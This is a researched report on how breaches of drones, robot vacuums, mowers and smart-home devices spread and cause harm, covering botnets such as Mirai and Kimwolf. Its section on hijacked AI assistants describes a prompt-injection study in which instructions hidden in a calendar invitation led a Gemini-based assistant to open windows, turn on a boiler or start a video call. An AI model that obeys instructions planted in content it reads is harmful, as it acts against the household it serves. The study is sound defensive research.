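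Euronews' *Bundeswehr besorgt nach Cyberangriff auf deutsche Drohnenfirma Quantum* (2026) reports that the Bundeswehr stopped flying all of the company's drones and that the drones missed a military exercise. Flights had resumed by 13 November, roughly two weeks after the company discovered the attack. The company says operators face no risk. Nobody has shown that the malicious file got into an aircraft, and it is not known how many customers installed it. Federalna's *Cyber napad na njemačkog proizvođača dronova* (2026) reports that three German security agencies were investigating and that the attackers had not been identified.

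After the breach, the Bundeswehr grounded the fleet itself because it could not quickly tell which systems were safe. No one has shown that the attackers commanded any of the drones. The harm was lost flying time, which depended as much on how long the checks took as on what the file could do. No other customer stopped flying, although the Spanish and Dutch armed forces also use QBase and a version of it works with civilian survey drones.

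A breach at one parts supplier can put several makers' drones at risk. CubePilot, an Australian company, makes autopilot hardware for aircraft, boats, submarines and ground vehicles, according to Defence Connect's *CubePilot boss confirms defence systems taken offline after ‘security incident’*. Some of its systems went offline in July 2026, and Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Aussie UAS supplier warns of suspected cyber attack* that an investigation was under way. Antipov (2026) wrote in *Дронам едва не промыли мозги. Хакеры захватили инфраструктуру CubePilot* that attackers had seized the company's infrastructure, but presented this as a near miss for the drones.

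Attackers also exaggerate. In June 2026 Handala, a group linked to Iran, claimed that for months it had seen everything that FBI drones recorded. AFP's *Iran-linked group claims hack of FBI drones* reports that the monitoring group SITE disputed the photos and footage Handala offered as proof. Even if the claim were true, it would mean that Handala had accessed the drones' data, not that it had controlled them.

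There seems to be no public record of anyone taking over a drone delivery fleet or light show. Both depend on central software that assigns routes to many drones, so a takeover is possible. A flaw in DJI's servers has already exposed its robot vacuums. Fear of such access is also one motive for restrictions on foreign drones.

### What a drone does when it loses its link or position

The programmed response to a fault is called a failsafe. Most drones use some combination of these:

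- **Hover** and wait for the link to come back. This needs a position, since the drone otherwise drifts with the wind, and it drains the battery.
- **Return** to the starting point. This also needs a position, as well as a height that clears everything on the way.
- **Land** on the spot. The drone can do this without a link or a position, but there may be a road or a crowd underneath.
- **Fall**, because the flight controller has crashed or because the software has cut the motors. Some light-show drones cut them deliberately on leaving a set area, to avoid flying off into the audience.

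If a jammer blocks only the pilot's link, the drone can still fly home. If it also blocks satellite navigation, the drone may only be able to drift and land. Spoofing is worse in one respect, because a drone with a false position may not trigger its failsafe.

Failsafes can go wrong even without an attacker. *HIFuzz* (2023) describes a flight in which a drone returning home headed for a point alarmingly close to the ground, and the pilot had to take over. The system specified heights above sea level, which don't show how far the drone is from the ground. A pilot in charge of 20 drones can't take over all of them at once.

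If each of 100 drones has an independent 1 percent chance of coming down during a flight, one drone comes down per flight on average, and the chance of losing all 100 together is practically zero. If instead a single signal has a 1 percent chance of bringing them all down, the average loss is still one drone per flight, but all 100 come down together in one flight out of 100 on average. Safety records based on single drones don't measure the risk of one signal bringing down the whole group.

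This happened on a small scale in Hong Kong in 2018, when dozens of drones fell out of a light show over the harbour and the organisers blamed GPS jamming. A return command can also cause trouble, even when every drone obeys it correctly. If 50 delivery drones fly back to a depot where one can land every 30 seconds, the last waits about 25 minutes, which is probably longer than its battery lasts. The drones may also converge at the same height unless the operator has assigned them different heights.

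### How badly a falling drone can hurt someone

A moving object's kinetic energy is half its mass times the square of its speed. A 0.9 kg drone striking at 15 metres per second therefore has ½ × 0.9 × 15² ≈ 101 joules. Without air resistance, a drone would reach that speed after falling about 11.5 metres, the height of a four-storey building.

US rules for routine flight over people use limits of 11 and 25 foot-pounds, or about 15 and 34 joules, depending on the category of drone. The limits refer to the injury that a rigid object would cause by transferring that much energy to a person. The example drone carries 101 joules, three to seven times the limits, but it would not transfer all of that. It keeps some energy if it glances off, and its arms and plastic shell absorb some as they bend and break. It would meet the lower limit if it transferred no more than about 15 percent of its energy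 to the person, and the higher one if it transferred no more than about a third. A solid battery hitting a skull squarely transfers much more than a flexible arm hitting a shoulder, and neither limit fully covers cuts from the propellers.

Speed makes a large difference. At 8.7 metres per second, the same drone carries only 34 joules, so no impact could exceed the higher limit. Without air resistance, it would reach that speed after falling just under four metres. A 0.3 kg light-show drone also carries about 34 joules at 15 metres per second, but low weight does not guarantee safety. In Orlando in December 2024, a light-show drone hit a seven-year-old boy, who needed heart surgery. Investigators' early findings pointed to mistakes in setting up the show, not to an attack.

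The number of people hurt depends mostly on where the drones come down. In an invented example, 500 drones fall during a show and a tenth of them land among spectators standing one to a square metre. If a drone hits someone when it lands within the 0.3 square metres around them, about 500 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 15 people are hit. If the same 500 drones fell over open water with the audience well back, they would probably injure nobody.

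## Tracing how one breach reaches many homes

An analyst can trace control of a household device much as for a car, working outwards from the device through the hub and the manufacturer's cloud service to the owner's account or a linked assistant. Most steps outwards take in more devices:

| Shared point of control | What it reaches | Typical way in |
|---|---|---|
| The device's own radio | one device, from nearby | a flaw in its Bluetooth or Wi-Fi link |
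| Hub or router | one home | a weak password or old software |
| Owner's account | every device on the account | a reused password, or a former partner who knows it |
| AI assistant | every device the owner has linked to it | text that it mistakes for an instruction |
| Manufacturer's cloud service | every connected device of that type | a missing permission check |
| Cloud platform that several brands share | devices sold under many names | the same |

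Buyers usually can't tell which platform a product uses. *Over 1 Million Baby Monitors, Security Cameras Exposed Through Meari Flaws* (Underhill, 2026) reports that Meari Technology supplies hardware, apps and servers to more than 300 camera brands. Flaws in Meari's platform became public in May 2026 and may have exposed pictures from inside homes and nurseries. Consumer Reports' *Report Sparks Security Concerns About Meari Technology Baby Monitors* says up to 1.1 million devices were vulnerable. A parent who rejected one brand as unsafe could have bought another that used the same servers.

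A platform can also fail to keep its customers' data apart. *Cybersecurity AI* (2026) describes an AI tool that tested three consumer robots, including the HOBOT S7 Pro window cleaner. With credentials from the HOBOT app, the tool retrieved another company's product description from the cloud platform Gizwits. The description covered a smart air conditioner and listed seven settings that can be changed remotely. The testers gained no control over anyone's air conditioner. As with the login product that two carmakers shared, HOBOT's own inventory would not have revealed the link between the two companies.

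### Ranking devices by what a false command can do

The number of devices an attacker can reach matters less if the most harmful command can only turn on a lamp. The table ranks common devices by the physical harm that one false command could do. The ranking relies partly on judgement.

| Device | What an intruder could do | Worst plausible harm | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical aids | change or stop a treatment | death | dose limits, alarms, often short radio range |
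| Ovens | heat an unattended kitchen | fire | some models need a press of a button on the oven |
| Moving robots | drive into someone, or fall | anything from a bruise to a fatal injury | weight, speed, and stops that software cannot override |
| Heating | switch off in frost, or overheat a room | serious illness in a frail person | the temperature changes slowly, so people may notice |
| Locks and windows | open the home | burglary or assault | somebody has to go there |
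| Cameras and microphones | watch and listen | stalking or blackmail | very little once the feed is open |

Cameras would rank first for harm to privacy. Unlike the other devices, a hacked camera does harm while working normally, so its owner may never notice a stranger watching. If an attacker turns off the heating, the owner may notice the cold within hours.

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) built a more formal scale by adapting a car-industry standard for assessing cyber risk. They score each attack separately for its effects on money, daily operations, safety and privacy, then take the highest of the four scores. Opening a window scores "severe" for safety, because a burglar could climb in, and "critical" for privacy. Turning on a boiler or the lights scores only "moderate" for safety. Taking the highest score avoids adding up different kinds of harm, but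 it gives a stolen email and a threat to life the same overall rating.

The harm from a breach depends as much on who lives in the home as on which device is breached. Losing the heating for a night is a nuisance to a healthy adult but dangerous for a newborn baby. *Security and Privacy in Virtual and Robotic Assistive Systems* (2026) associates voice assistants mainly with privacy violations and unauthorised control of other devices. It associates physically assistive robots with these risks and with physical harm. People who depend on an assistive robot may also be less able to get out of its way.

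There is little evidence for the top of the ranking. In 2019 Medtronic recalled some insulin pumps because someone nearby could have changed the dose by radio, but US regulators knew of no patients harmed by an attacker. The same year, several owners of the June, a connected countertop oven, found that their ovens had heated up overnight. The company blamed accidental taps in the app. No attacker was involved, but an intruder with access to the app could have sent the same command.

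### The DJI Romo

In February 2026 Sammy Azdoufal, who leads AI strategy at a holiday-rental company, wanted to steer his new DJI Romo robot vacuum with a PlayStation controller. He extracted the token that proved his ownership to DJI's servers and used it in an app he had built. About 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries responded, according to The Verge's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor*.

DJI's servers used a common messaging system in which each device posts messages under its own heading and other programs subscribe to the headings they need. The servers checked that an owner's token was genuine but didn't limit it to that owner's robot, so a single subscription could cover the whole fleet. The same kind of mistake can expose a whole fleet of cars to an unlock command.

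DJI correctly pointed out that the robots had always encrypted their connection to the servers, but this was irrelevant because the encryption protected messages only on the way to the server (DroneXL, 2026). Anyone the server accepted could read them unencrypted.

Azdoufal demonstrated the access to The Verge on 10 February. In nine minutes, his laptop catalogued 6,700 devices and collected more than 100,000 messages, which contained serial numbers, the rooms being cleaned and the obstacles encountered. DJI's portable power stations used the same servers and brought the total to over 10,000 devices. Using only the serial number of a vacuum that a Verge journalist was reviewing, Azdoufal could tell that it was cleaning the living room and had 80 percent of its battery left. Within minutes, he had an accurate floor plan of the journalist's home. DJI had designed the Romo to store its maps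 on the robot, according to DroneXL, but this did not protect the maps when the robot transmitted them.

The figure of 7,000 is well supported for maps and status reports, but the evidence is slightly weaker for video and steering. Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* (2026) reports that Azdoufal had access to the cameras and microphones of nearly all the robots. He told The Verge that he had tested remote control and live video with a friend. By the time of the demonstration, DJI had blocked both for other people's robots, so he showed the journalist the camera on his own robot, which he opened without the PIN. The figure for cameras therefore rests on his account and DJI's admission that strangers could in theory have watched live video.

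Azdoufal, who is not a security professional, used Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding assistant, to work out how DJI's app communicated with the servers. Lichtenberg (2026), in *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*, argues that such tools let people with less technical knowledge find and exploit flaws. The flaw already existed and Claude Code broke no encryption, but it shortened the tedious work of understanding an undocumented system, which had previously kept most curious owners away. Manufacturers can therefore no longer count on obscurity to hide a missing check. The AI tool in *Cybersecurity AI* found 17 flaws in the HOBOT window cleaner, more than in either of the other two robots.

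DJI and Azdoufal disagree about the repair. DJI says it found the flaw itself in late January and released a first fix on 8 February. That fix had not reached all its servers, so it released a second on 10 February. Early that day, the company told The Verge that it had resolved the problem the week before. About half an hour later, Azdoufal showed the journalist thousands of vacuums still transmitting their positions. By the next morning, his program could no longer find any vacuums, including his own.

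Azdoufal doubts that DJI discovered the flaw before he did. He also said two other weaknesses remained: the missing PIN check and one so serious that The Verge withheld the details. DroneXL reported that at least one was still open on 17 February. DJI's *Security and Continuous Improvement* says that updates "fully resolve the issue", which can be true of the missing permission check even if other flaws were still open. The company later promised Azdoufal $30,000 for one of his findings but did not specify which, according to DroneDJ's *DJI fixes ROMO security bug that exposed thousands of homes*.

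The company's statements about misuse also differ slightly. It first told The Verge that nearly all the suspicious activity came from researchers, with "only a handful of potential exceptions". In a later account, it said it had found no evidence of misuse and did not mention the exceptions. The account also lists three security certifications that the Romo holds, including one to a European standard for household devices, but these did not guarantee that the servers behind the robot checked permissions.

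In September DJI announced a successor with a setting called Local Data Mode, which cuts the robot's internet connection, according to TechRadar's *DJI's second-gen Romo robot vacuum*. An intruder in DJI's cloud cannot reach a vacuum in that mode, but the owner also cannot control it from outside the home.

### Strangers who used the machines against their owners

In 2024 intruders took over Ecovacs robot vacuums in several American homes. They chased pets with the machines and shouted racist slurs through the speakers. Ecovacs blamed passwords that owners had reused from other websites, which would mean the intruders got in one account at a time. Security researchers had found that only the app checked the PIN protecting the camera, so someone who bypassed the app could watch without the PIN.

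Azdoufal could reach thousands of vacuums and used his access to report the flaw. The Ecovacs intruders are known to have reached only a few homes, but they frightened the people living there. The number of devices an intruder can reach limits the possible harm but doesn't indicate what the intruder intends. The Ecovacs victims found out only because the intruders made a noise. If the intruders had watched quietly, most owners would have had nothing to report, so known cases probably undercount spying more than harassment.

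Larger cases of spying come to light when someone sells the footage. In 2025, South Korean police said they had arrested four people on suspicion of hacking about 120,000 internet-connected cameras in homes and businesses, in several cases to sell sexual footage. Many of the cameras had simple passwords.

Some manufacturers secure their devices much better than others. The Verge reports that South Korean agencies tested robot vacuums in 2025 and found that intruders could watch through a Dreame model's camera and steal photos from an Ecovacs and a Narwal. Samsung and LG models received high marks, and a Roborock also did well.

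### Robots heavy enough to injure someone

A robot vacuum is too light to do much damage by driving into an adult, but a robot lawn mower can be heavy enough to. Yarbo's yard robot, which mows grass or clears snow depending on the attachment, weighs about 90 kg. In *A hacker ran me over with a robot lawn mower*, Hollister (2026) describes lying in front of one in the United States while the security researcher Andreas Makris steered it from Germany, nearly 6,000 miles away. The robot climbed onto Hollister's chest before Makris backed it off.

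They had switched the blades off and drove the robot in reverse so that its tracks would touch him first. The test shows that an outsider could drive a heavy machine onto someone, but not whether the robot would have detected a person while driving forwards. Makris also says that a remote command can release the emergency stop after somebody has pressed it. If so, the button does not protect people from an intruder, though it still protects them in an accident.

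Makris was tracking more than 11,000 of the robots, and TechRadar's *Attack of the AI lawnmowers* reports that they were in over 30 countries. They all had the same administrator password, and if an owner changed it, the next software update restored it. The access also exposed owners' email addresses, Wi-Fi passwords and exact locations. Hollister checked this by driving to two of the addresses, where the owners recognised their own passwords.

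*CVE-2026-7368* (2026), a public record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes one of the flaws. Yarbo's cloud service lacked the same check as in the Romo case, so it did not limit an account to its own robots. Even if Yarbo had removed the shared password, an intruder with any one customer's login could still have reached the whole fleet.

Makris published his findings before Yarbo had a fix, because its support staff had told him that the remote access was a safe feature. A day later, the company's co-founder confirmed the main findings, as Hollister (2026) reports in *Here is Yarbo’s promise to fix the robot mower*. Yarbo said that it had temporarily disabled the remote connections that its engineers used for diagnosis. It promised to give each robot its own credentials, but planned to keep remote access for authorised staff when the owner agrees. Yarbo later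 said that the key improvements were in place. Part of the fix is new software for the robot, which reaches only machines that their owners connect to the internet.

The HOBOT window cleaner could hurt someone by falling. *Cybersecurity AI* reports that it accepted Bluetooth commands from up to about 70 metres away without checking who sent them, and that an attacker could switch off the suction while the robot was on a window. If the robot weighed 1.5 kg (an assumed weight) and fell 10 metres, it would land with about 1.5 × 9.8 × 10 ≈ 147 joules, about 1.5 times the energy of the 0.9 kg drone in the earlier example. Window robots usually come with a safety rope, which would prevent the fall if the owner had attached it. As with the KARR car alarms, the short radio range would limit an attacker to nearby devices.

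### Hijacked AI assistants

Nassi and colleagues showed that a stranger can also operate household devices by sending the owner a message. They tested assistants built on Gemini, Google's AI model, and used only their own accounts and devices. The attacker sent a calendar invitation with instructions hidden in its title. When the user asked about the week's events, the assistant read the title, treated it as part of its own instructions, and turned on the boiler, opened the windows or switched on the lights.

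The assistant consists of several specialised agents under a central one. To guard against such an attack, Google had blocked the calendar agent from starting the agent that controls the home. But the calendar agent passed the invitation's text to the central agent, which could start any of them. The hidden instructions took effect after the user's next ordinary reply, such as a thank-you.

The study covers 14 attacks, which also include deleting appointments, stealing email subject lines and starting a video call that showed the user. Not all of them were new demonstrations. Nassi and colleagues took the disinformation attack from an earlier blog post, and they only describe how attackers could use the email theft to build a worm that spreads by email. They rate 73 percent of the threats as high to critical, but their list shows ten out of 14, or 71 percent.

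These ratings are the study's main measure of success. It does not report how often each attack worked over repeated attempts, which would be more useful for estimating harm. What it calls likelihood is really the ease of an attack, averaged over six factors that each score from 0 to 3:

| Factor | Without the proposed defences | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 3 | 1 |
| Expertise | 2 | 1 |
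| Opportunity | 3 | 3 |
| Knowledge needed | 2 | 0 |
| Preparation time | 3 | 0 |
| Action by the user | 2 | 2 |
| Average | 2.5 | 1.17 |

An average of 2.4 or more counts as "very likely", and anything from 0.6 up to 1.2 as "unlikely". The defended assistant only just qualifies as unlikely. If attackers needed slightly less skill than Nassi and colleagues assume, and the skill score rose by one point, the average would be 1.33 and opening the windows would go from a medium risk back to a high one on their scale. The scores in the right-hand column are also predictions, because the team did not attack an assistant with all the defences.

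Nassi and colleagues reported the flaws to Google in February 2025. In a response included in the paper, Google says its assistant now asks users to confirm sensitive actions, including device control, and that it has improved its filters for suspicious links and hidden instructions. Google also says it reran the original attacks and many variations in internal tests and found the defences robust, but it gives no figures. Asking for confirmation is probably the most dependable of these measures, because it works even when the filters miss an attack. It fails if users get so many requests that they approve them without reading.

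An attacker can easily send the same invitation to thousands of people, but the attack works only on those whose calendars accept it and who then ask the assistant about their events. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), which analyses a version that starts a video call, notes that the assistant may not retrieve the poisoned event at all. The attacker also had no way to send further commands. Each home would therefore respond at a different time or not at all, which makes the method a poor way to strain the power grid by switching on many heaters at once. It is better suited to targeting one victim.

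### How much of the harm is physical

The documented harm from breaches of household devices is mostly spying, harassment and loss of service. In November 2016, for example, a denial-of-service attack on heating controllers left two apartment blocks in Lappeenranta, Finland, without proper heating in cold weather. Intruders also recruit household devices into botnets, usually without the owners noticing. The OECD's *Security Flaw in DJI ROMO Robot Vacuums Exposes Thousands to Privacy Breach*, an AI-generated entry in an incident database, lists psychological harm and harm to rights, but no injuries.

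The evidence that a breach could physically injure someone comes mainly from demonstrations such as the mower test and the opened windows. Nobody seems to have documented a death or serious injury caused by a stranger remotely taking over a household device. That is some evidence that such injuries are rare, but investigators may not look for an intruder after a kitchen fire, and the fire may destroy the device's records. Heavy robots are still uncommon in homes, so past injuries are a poor guide to what a breach could do once millions of people own these robots.

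### Access that a partner already has

A violent partner can misuse a smart home without finding a security flaw. One person in a household often installs the devices and holds the main account, and can then watch the cameras, change the heating or lock the doors from anywhere. This access may continue after that person moves out. In 2018 a British court jailed a man who had listened to his estranged wife through a wall-mounted tablet that controlled the family's heating and lights. A British parliamentary committee warned in 2023 that abuse through connected technology was becoming more common.

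Counts of breached fleets do not include this harm because each case involves one home and every command comes from a valid account. Suppose, as an invented example, that it happened in one in every thousand of 50 million connected households in a year. That would be 50,000 households, about seven times as many as the Romo flaw exposed, and the harm in each would probably be much worse than having a floor plan exposed. Better permission checks on the manufacturer's servers would not protect any of these households.

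AI assistants could give a former partner another way into a smart home. Nassi and colleagues point out that a calendar set to accept invitations only from known senders may still accept one from a spouse, a colleague or a former friend.

Removing the abuser's access is harder than changing a password. The victim may not know which devices and accounts exist, and a sudden loss of access can alert the abuser and provoke violence. Resetting a device can also erase the records that would prove the abuse. Manufacturers could make it easy for any resident to remove another person from the account, but an abuser could use the same feature to lock out the victim.

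## Estimating how fast a breach spreads

How fast a breach spreads determines whether anyone has time to stop it partway. The speed depends mainly on whether the attacker commands the devices through a shared server or has to infect them one by one.

### Central command

An intruder in a backend barely needs to spread, because the devices are already connected and ready to receive instructions. A recent criminal example is XCPE, a botnet of more than 1.3 million Android TV boxes that Google and its partners shut down in late October 2026. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* (2026), the manufacturer, Videostrong, deliberately built a hidden way into the boxes and sold access to criminals. IntelFusions' *Google takes down TV box maker's 1.3 million-device botnet* (2026) explains that each infected box kept a connection open to receive orders.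 The botnet could grow only as fast as people bought and switched on the boxes, but an order could reach all those online within moments.

If 70 percent of a fleet is online when an intruder sends a command, about 70 percent receives it almost at once. The rest receive it when they reconnect, if the command is still queued on the server. A car in an underground garage could take days to reconnect.

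Some backend flaws take longer to exploit across many devices because the attacker has to repeat the work for each one. Exploiting the flaw in Kia's dealer website took about 30 seconds per car. At that rate, one person would need 347 days to compromise a million cars. A program making 1,000 attempts in parallel would need a little over eight hours, if the website could handle the load and nobody noticed.

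### Spread from device to device

A worm starts slowly because few devices are passing it on at first. The simplest model of its growth is:

dI/dt = bI(1 − I/N)

- I is the number of infected devices at time t.
- dI/dt is the rate at which that number grows, in devices per hour.
- N is the number of devices the worm is able to infect.
- b is the number of new infections that each infected device causes per hour while almost all the targets are still uninfected.

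The term 1 − I/N is the share of targets still uninfected. It is close to 1 early on, so growth is exponential and the number of infected devices doubles every ln 2 / b hours (about 0.693 / b). As I approaches N, the term shrinks towards zero and growth stops.

A doubling time of 75 minutes, or 1.25 hours, gives b = 0.693 / 1.25 ≈ 0.55 per hour, so each infected device infects another about every 1.8 hours. The table starts with one infected device and compares unlimited growth with growth among 250,000 targets:

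| Hours | Doublings | Infected, no limit | Infected, 250,000 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 10 | 8 | 256 | 256 |
| 15 | 12 | 4,096 | about 4,030 |
| 20 | 16 | 65,536 | about 51,900 |
| 25 | 20 | 1.05 million | about 202,000 |
| 30 | 24 | 16.8 million | about 246,000 |

After 15 hours the two columns differ by less than 2 percent, so early counts are almost no help in predicting where the growth will stop. With 250,000 targets, the infected share then climbs from 10 to 90 percent in about eight hours.

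### How Mirai compares with the model

Mirai, a botnet of cameras, video recorders and home routers, appeared in August 2016. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) reconstructs its growth from traffic to 4.7 million monitored internet addresses. Infected devices probed random addresses for new victims, and their probes had a mark that ordinary traffic almost never has.

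The team measured an initial doubling time of 75 minutes and counted 64,500 infected devices after 20 hours. Unlimited growth from one device at that rate predicts 65,536, but the close match is a coincidence, because Mirai already had 834 devices searching within the first minute and had infected 11,000 within ten. If those 834 had kept doubling every 75 minutes, they would have taken over more than 90 percent of 250,000 targets within 15 hours. But the average doubling time between the tenth minute and the twentieth hour was nearly eight hours.

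A single machine had searched the internet for about two hours before the outbreak and may have built up a list of targets, which would explain the initial burst. The slowdown probably came from how Mirai worked. Infected devices found others that still had factory passwords and reported them to a server, and a separate program then installed the malicious software. Antonakakis and colleagues suggest that this program, the devices' weak hardware and the trial-and-error guessing of passwords may have slowed the spread. Earlier worms on ordinary computers spread faster. Code Red infections doubled every 37 minutes and Blaster infections every nine.

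The number of possible targets also changed. Mirai levelled off at 200,000 to 300,000 infected devices in September. In late November a new variant began exploiting a flaw in the remote management of home routers, and the total briefly reached 600,000. It fell to about 100,000 by the end of February 2017, after Deutsche Telekom had patched its customers' routers and other network operators had apparently intervened. Infections on Telefónica Colombia's network dropped by 98.5 percent.

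The simple model cannot produce a fall, because in it no device ever recovers. Adding a term for recovery fixes this:

dI/dt = bI(1 − I/N) − cI

Here c is the share of infected devices that recover per hour. If c is smaller than b, the number of infected devices settles at N(1 − c/b), and if c is larger, the worm dies out. At Mirai's early speed, owners would have had to clean the average device within 1.8 hours of its infection to make the worm die out. Restarting a device removed Mirai, but Mirai could reinfect it if the password was unchanged.

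### Lamps that infect their neighbours

Mirai could try any address on the internet, but a worm that travels by short-range radio can reach only nearby devices. It therefore also needs enough of them close together to keep spreading.

In *IoT Goes Nuclear*, Ronen, O'Flynn and colleagues (2017) studied how a breach could spread between Philips Hue smart lamps, which communicate by a low-power radio standard called Zigbee. A lamp was supposed to accept a new controller only from a few centimetres away, but a bug let an ordinary Zigbee transmitter take it over from much farther away. The team also worked out the secret key that all lamps of the same model used for software updates, with equipment costing a few hundred dollars. In principle, an infected lamp could take over its neighbours and install the same infected software on them.

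Whether such a worm would cross a city depends on how many lamps there are. Imagine a map with a line between every two lamps that are within range of each other. If lamps are scarce, the lines form small separate clusters, and an infection stops at the edge of the cluster where it began. Above a certain density, called the percolation threshold, most of the clusters join into one that stretches across the city. (Stopped cars can cut up a road network at a similar threshold.) For lamps placed at random, the minimum number is:

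L = 1.128 × A / (π(D/2)²)

L is the number of lamps, A is the area of the city, D is the distance over which one lamp can infect another, and 1.128 is a constant from percolation theory. At the threshold, each lamp has an average of about 4.5 others within range. Ronen and colleagues applied the formula to Paris, with an area of 105 square kilometres and an assumed range of 100 metres, and got about 15,000 lamps. The result is very sensitive to the range:

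| Range | Lamps needed in Paris |
|---|---|
| 400 m, the advertised outdoor range | about 940 |
| 100 m, the team's assumption | about 15,000 |
| 30 m | about 168,000 |
| 1 m, the most that standard messages allow after the fix | about 151 million |

Philips engineers told the team that the range in a dense city could be less than 30 metres. The team had no reliable sales figures, but thought it almost certain that Paris already had more than 15,000 smart lamps. Reaching 168,000 would be much harder. The assumption of random placement is also doubtful, because people tend to buy several lamps for one home, and five lamps in a flat carry an infection barely farther than one does. A simulation can use real locations instead. Route Fifty's *Wi-Fi networks offer rich environment for spread of worms* (2009) describes one for Wi-Fi routers, based on maps made by people driving around cities with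 a receiver.

The lamp team showed that they could take over lamps remotely and load altered software onto lamps, but they never combined the two steps because they were afraid of creating a real worm. From a car about 50 metres away, they took over lamps in a university building. They also flew a drone towards an office block in Beersheba, Israel, from about 350 metres away and made the five lamps they had installed there blink SOS. In a separate test, they loaded altered software onto their own lamps, changing only the version label.

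The chain reaction across a city is therefore a calculation, as is the claim that it would take minutes. Paris is about 11.6 kilometres across, so an infection starting at one edge would need at least 116 jumps of 100 metres. The crossing would take about two hours if each jump took a minute, and nearly five days if each took an hour. Both jump times are invented, but Zigbee sends data slowly, and near the threshold the path from lamp to lamp winds a lot, which means more jumps.

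Philips's fix, released in October 2016, blocked the long-range takeover, but the lamps' software update process "remains vulnerable", according to slides by Ronen and colleagues. Someone who found another way to take over lamps from a distance could have revived the worm.

### Cars and robots

A worm could also pass between cars that exchange radio messages about their speed and position. Moving cars can carry an infection across a gap that would stop a lamp worm, but the infection has fewer directions to spread in along a road. Nekovee (2006), in *Modeling the Spread of Worm Epidemics in Vehicular Ad Hoc Networks*, modelled how such a worm might spread through motorway traffic. Infecting one car's onboard computer could be enough to start an outbreak.

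Trullols-Cruces and colleagues (2015), in *Worm epidemics in vehicular networks*, simulated a large road network and found that a reasonably fast worm could infect thousands of vehicles in minutes. Its speed depended on where it started, how many cars had the flaw, how many had vehicle-to-vehicle radios, and the range of those radios. They also studied stopping the worm through the mobile phone network, which can reach cars far ahead of the infection. Few cars have vehicle-to-vehicle radios yet, so for now attackers can reach many cars much faster by breaching a backend.

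Robots have come closer to spreading a real worm. In September 2025, Kevin Finisterre and Andreas Makris, the researcher who later steered the Yarbo mower, disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth set-up of several four-legged and humanoid robots from the Chinese company Unitree. The robots shared built-in keys, so someone nearby could take one over. An infected robot could then find and infect others within Bluetooth range. Nobody seems to have reported an outbreak.

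For a range of 30 metres, the lamp formula gives a threshold of about 1,600 robots per square kilometre. No city has close to that many on its streets, but a warehouse or trade fair could exceed that density. An infected robot could also bring the infection to another site if someone carries or sends it there.

### How Kimwolf got behind home routers

The largest recent outbreaks have spread through the internet, as Mirai did. Aisuru, a botnet of routers, cameras and similar devices, emerged in 2024. In October 2025 its operators used it to start Kimwolf, a variant that could infect devices behind a home router, according to Krebs on Security (2026), the site of the journalist Brian Krebs. A large existing botnet lets a new one skip the slow early stage of growth. At a constant doubling time, starting with 1,000 devices instead of one saves about ten doublings.

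Kimwolf got past the routers through residential proxy services, which rent out household internet connections so that customers' traffic appears to come from ordinary homes. Households often don't know this is happening, because the proxy software comes hidden in a cheap TV box. Many services did not stop customers from contacting other devices on the same home network, so an attacker could rent a connection and reach those devices from inside, where the router's block on outside connections did not apply. At least 67 percent of the compromised devices had a maintenance function that accepted commands without a password, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Kimwolf Android botnet infects over 2M devices via residential proxies*.

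Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the network company Lumen, reported a 300 percent surge in new infections by the Kimwolf botnet over seven days in early October, as quoted by The Hacker News (2026). By mid-October, the botnet had 800,000 devices. The Chinese research group XLab later counted about 1.8 million, according to Digital Watch's *New Kimwolf Android botnet linked to a record-breaking DDoS attacks*, and in January the security company Synthient put the total at two million or more.

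If the surge means that weekly infections quadrupled, Kimwolf was doubling about every three and a half days, which is about 67 times slower than Mirai's initial rate. It still grew to more than three times Mirai's peak size because it could reach far more devices. A Lumen researcher told CyberScoop that the devices behind routers were "an untapped population of bots" that no other botnet had been able to use.

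Kimwolf's operators controlled the infected devices through a central server, as in any other fleet. A botnet can therefore take months to build and still act all at once. In February 2026, the operators said they had accidentally disrupted I2P, a network for anonymous communication, by trying to connect 700,000 of the devices to it, as Krebs on Security (2026) reports.

### The police action and what came next

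On 19 March 2026, American, Canadian and German authorities acted against four botnets: Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad. Together the botnets had infected more than three million devices, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world's largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026). Their denial-of-service attacks had reached about 30 terabits per second. The Daily Perspective's *US seizes command centres for four massive botnets controlling 3 million devices* (2026) reports that the largest attack, in November 2025, reached 31.4 terabits per second.

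The authorities seized domains and servers, which cut the operators off but did not repair the devices. Lumen had already blocked more than 550 control servers in four months, but the operators restored service within hours, according to Security Affairs' *Lumen disrupts AISURU and Kimwolf botnet by blocking over 550 C2 servers*. Canadian police arrested Kimwolf's alleged operator in May, Krebs on Security reports.

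On 3 February, six weeks before the seizures, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a version of Kimwolf that is harder to shut down. It looks up the address of its control server in a directory on the Ethereum blockchain, so investigators have no domain company to serve with a court order. CyberScoop's *Kimwolf botnet rebuilt to survive takedowns, researchers say* notes that it is unclear whether the same people wrote both versions.

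Other botnets have competed for the same devices. JackSkid and several newer ones copied Kimwolf's method of getting past the router. In July 2026 the FBI and its partners seized hundreds of domains from NetNut, a proxy company that the authorities accused of running Popa, a botnet of TV boxes. The action against XCPE followed in the autumn. Google expected it to cut criminals off from at least 10 million more devices that their other software had infected, including some used for remote healthcare, according to Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026). Three weeks later, Udinmwen reported in *A new malware network is generating 40 billion fake ad requests* (2026) that BADBOX, an older botnet of TV boxes, had returned.

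KadNap, a new botnet that mainly infects Asus routers, had been growing for months but had reached only just over 14,000 devices when Black Lotus Labs described it. Its operators use it to relay other people's traffic and have carefully hidden its control servers, so they may care more about staying unnoticed than about size.

### How many devices are really within reach

The hardest number to estimate in the infection model is N, the number of devices a worm can infect. Suppose a company has sold 10 million cameras. If 60 percent are still in use, 80 percent of those are online and a quarter of those run the flawed software, 1.2 million are vulnerable. If home routers shield nine in ten of these, a worm that searches the internet can infect only 120,000, so using the sales figure for N would overestimate it by a factor of about 83.

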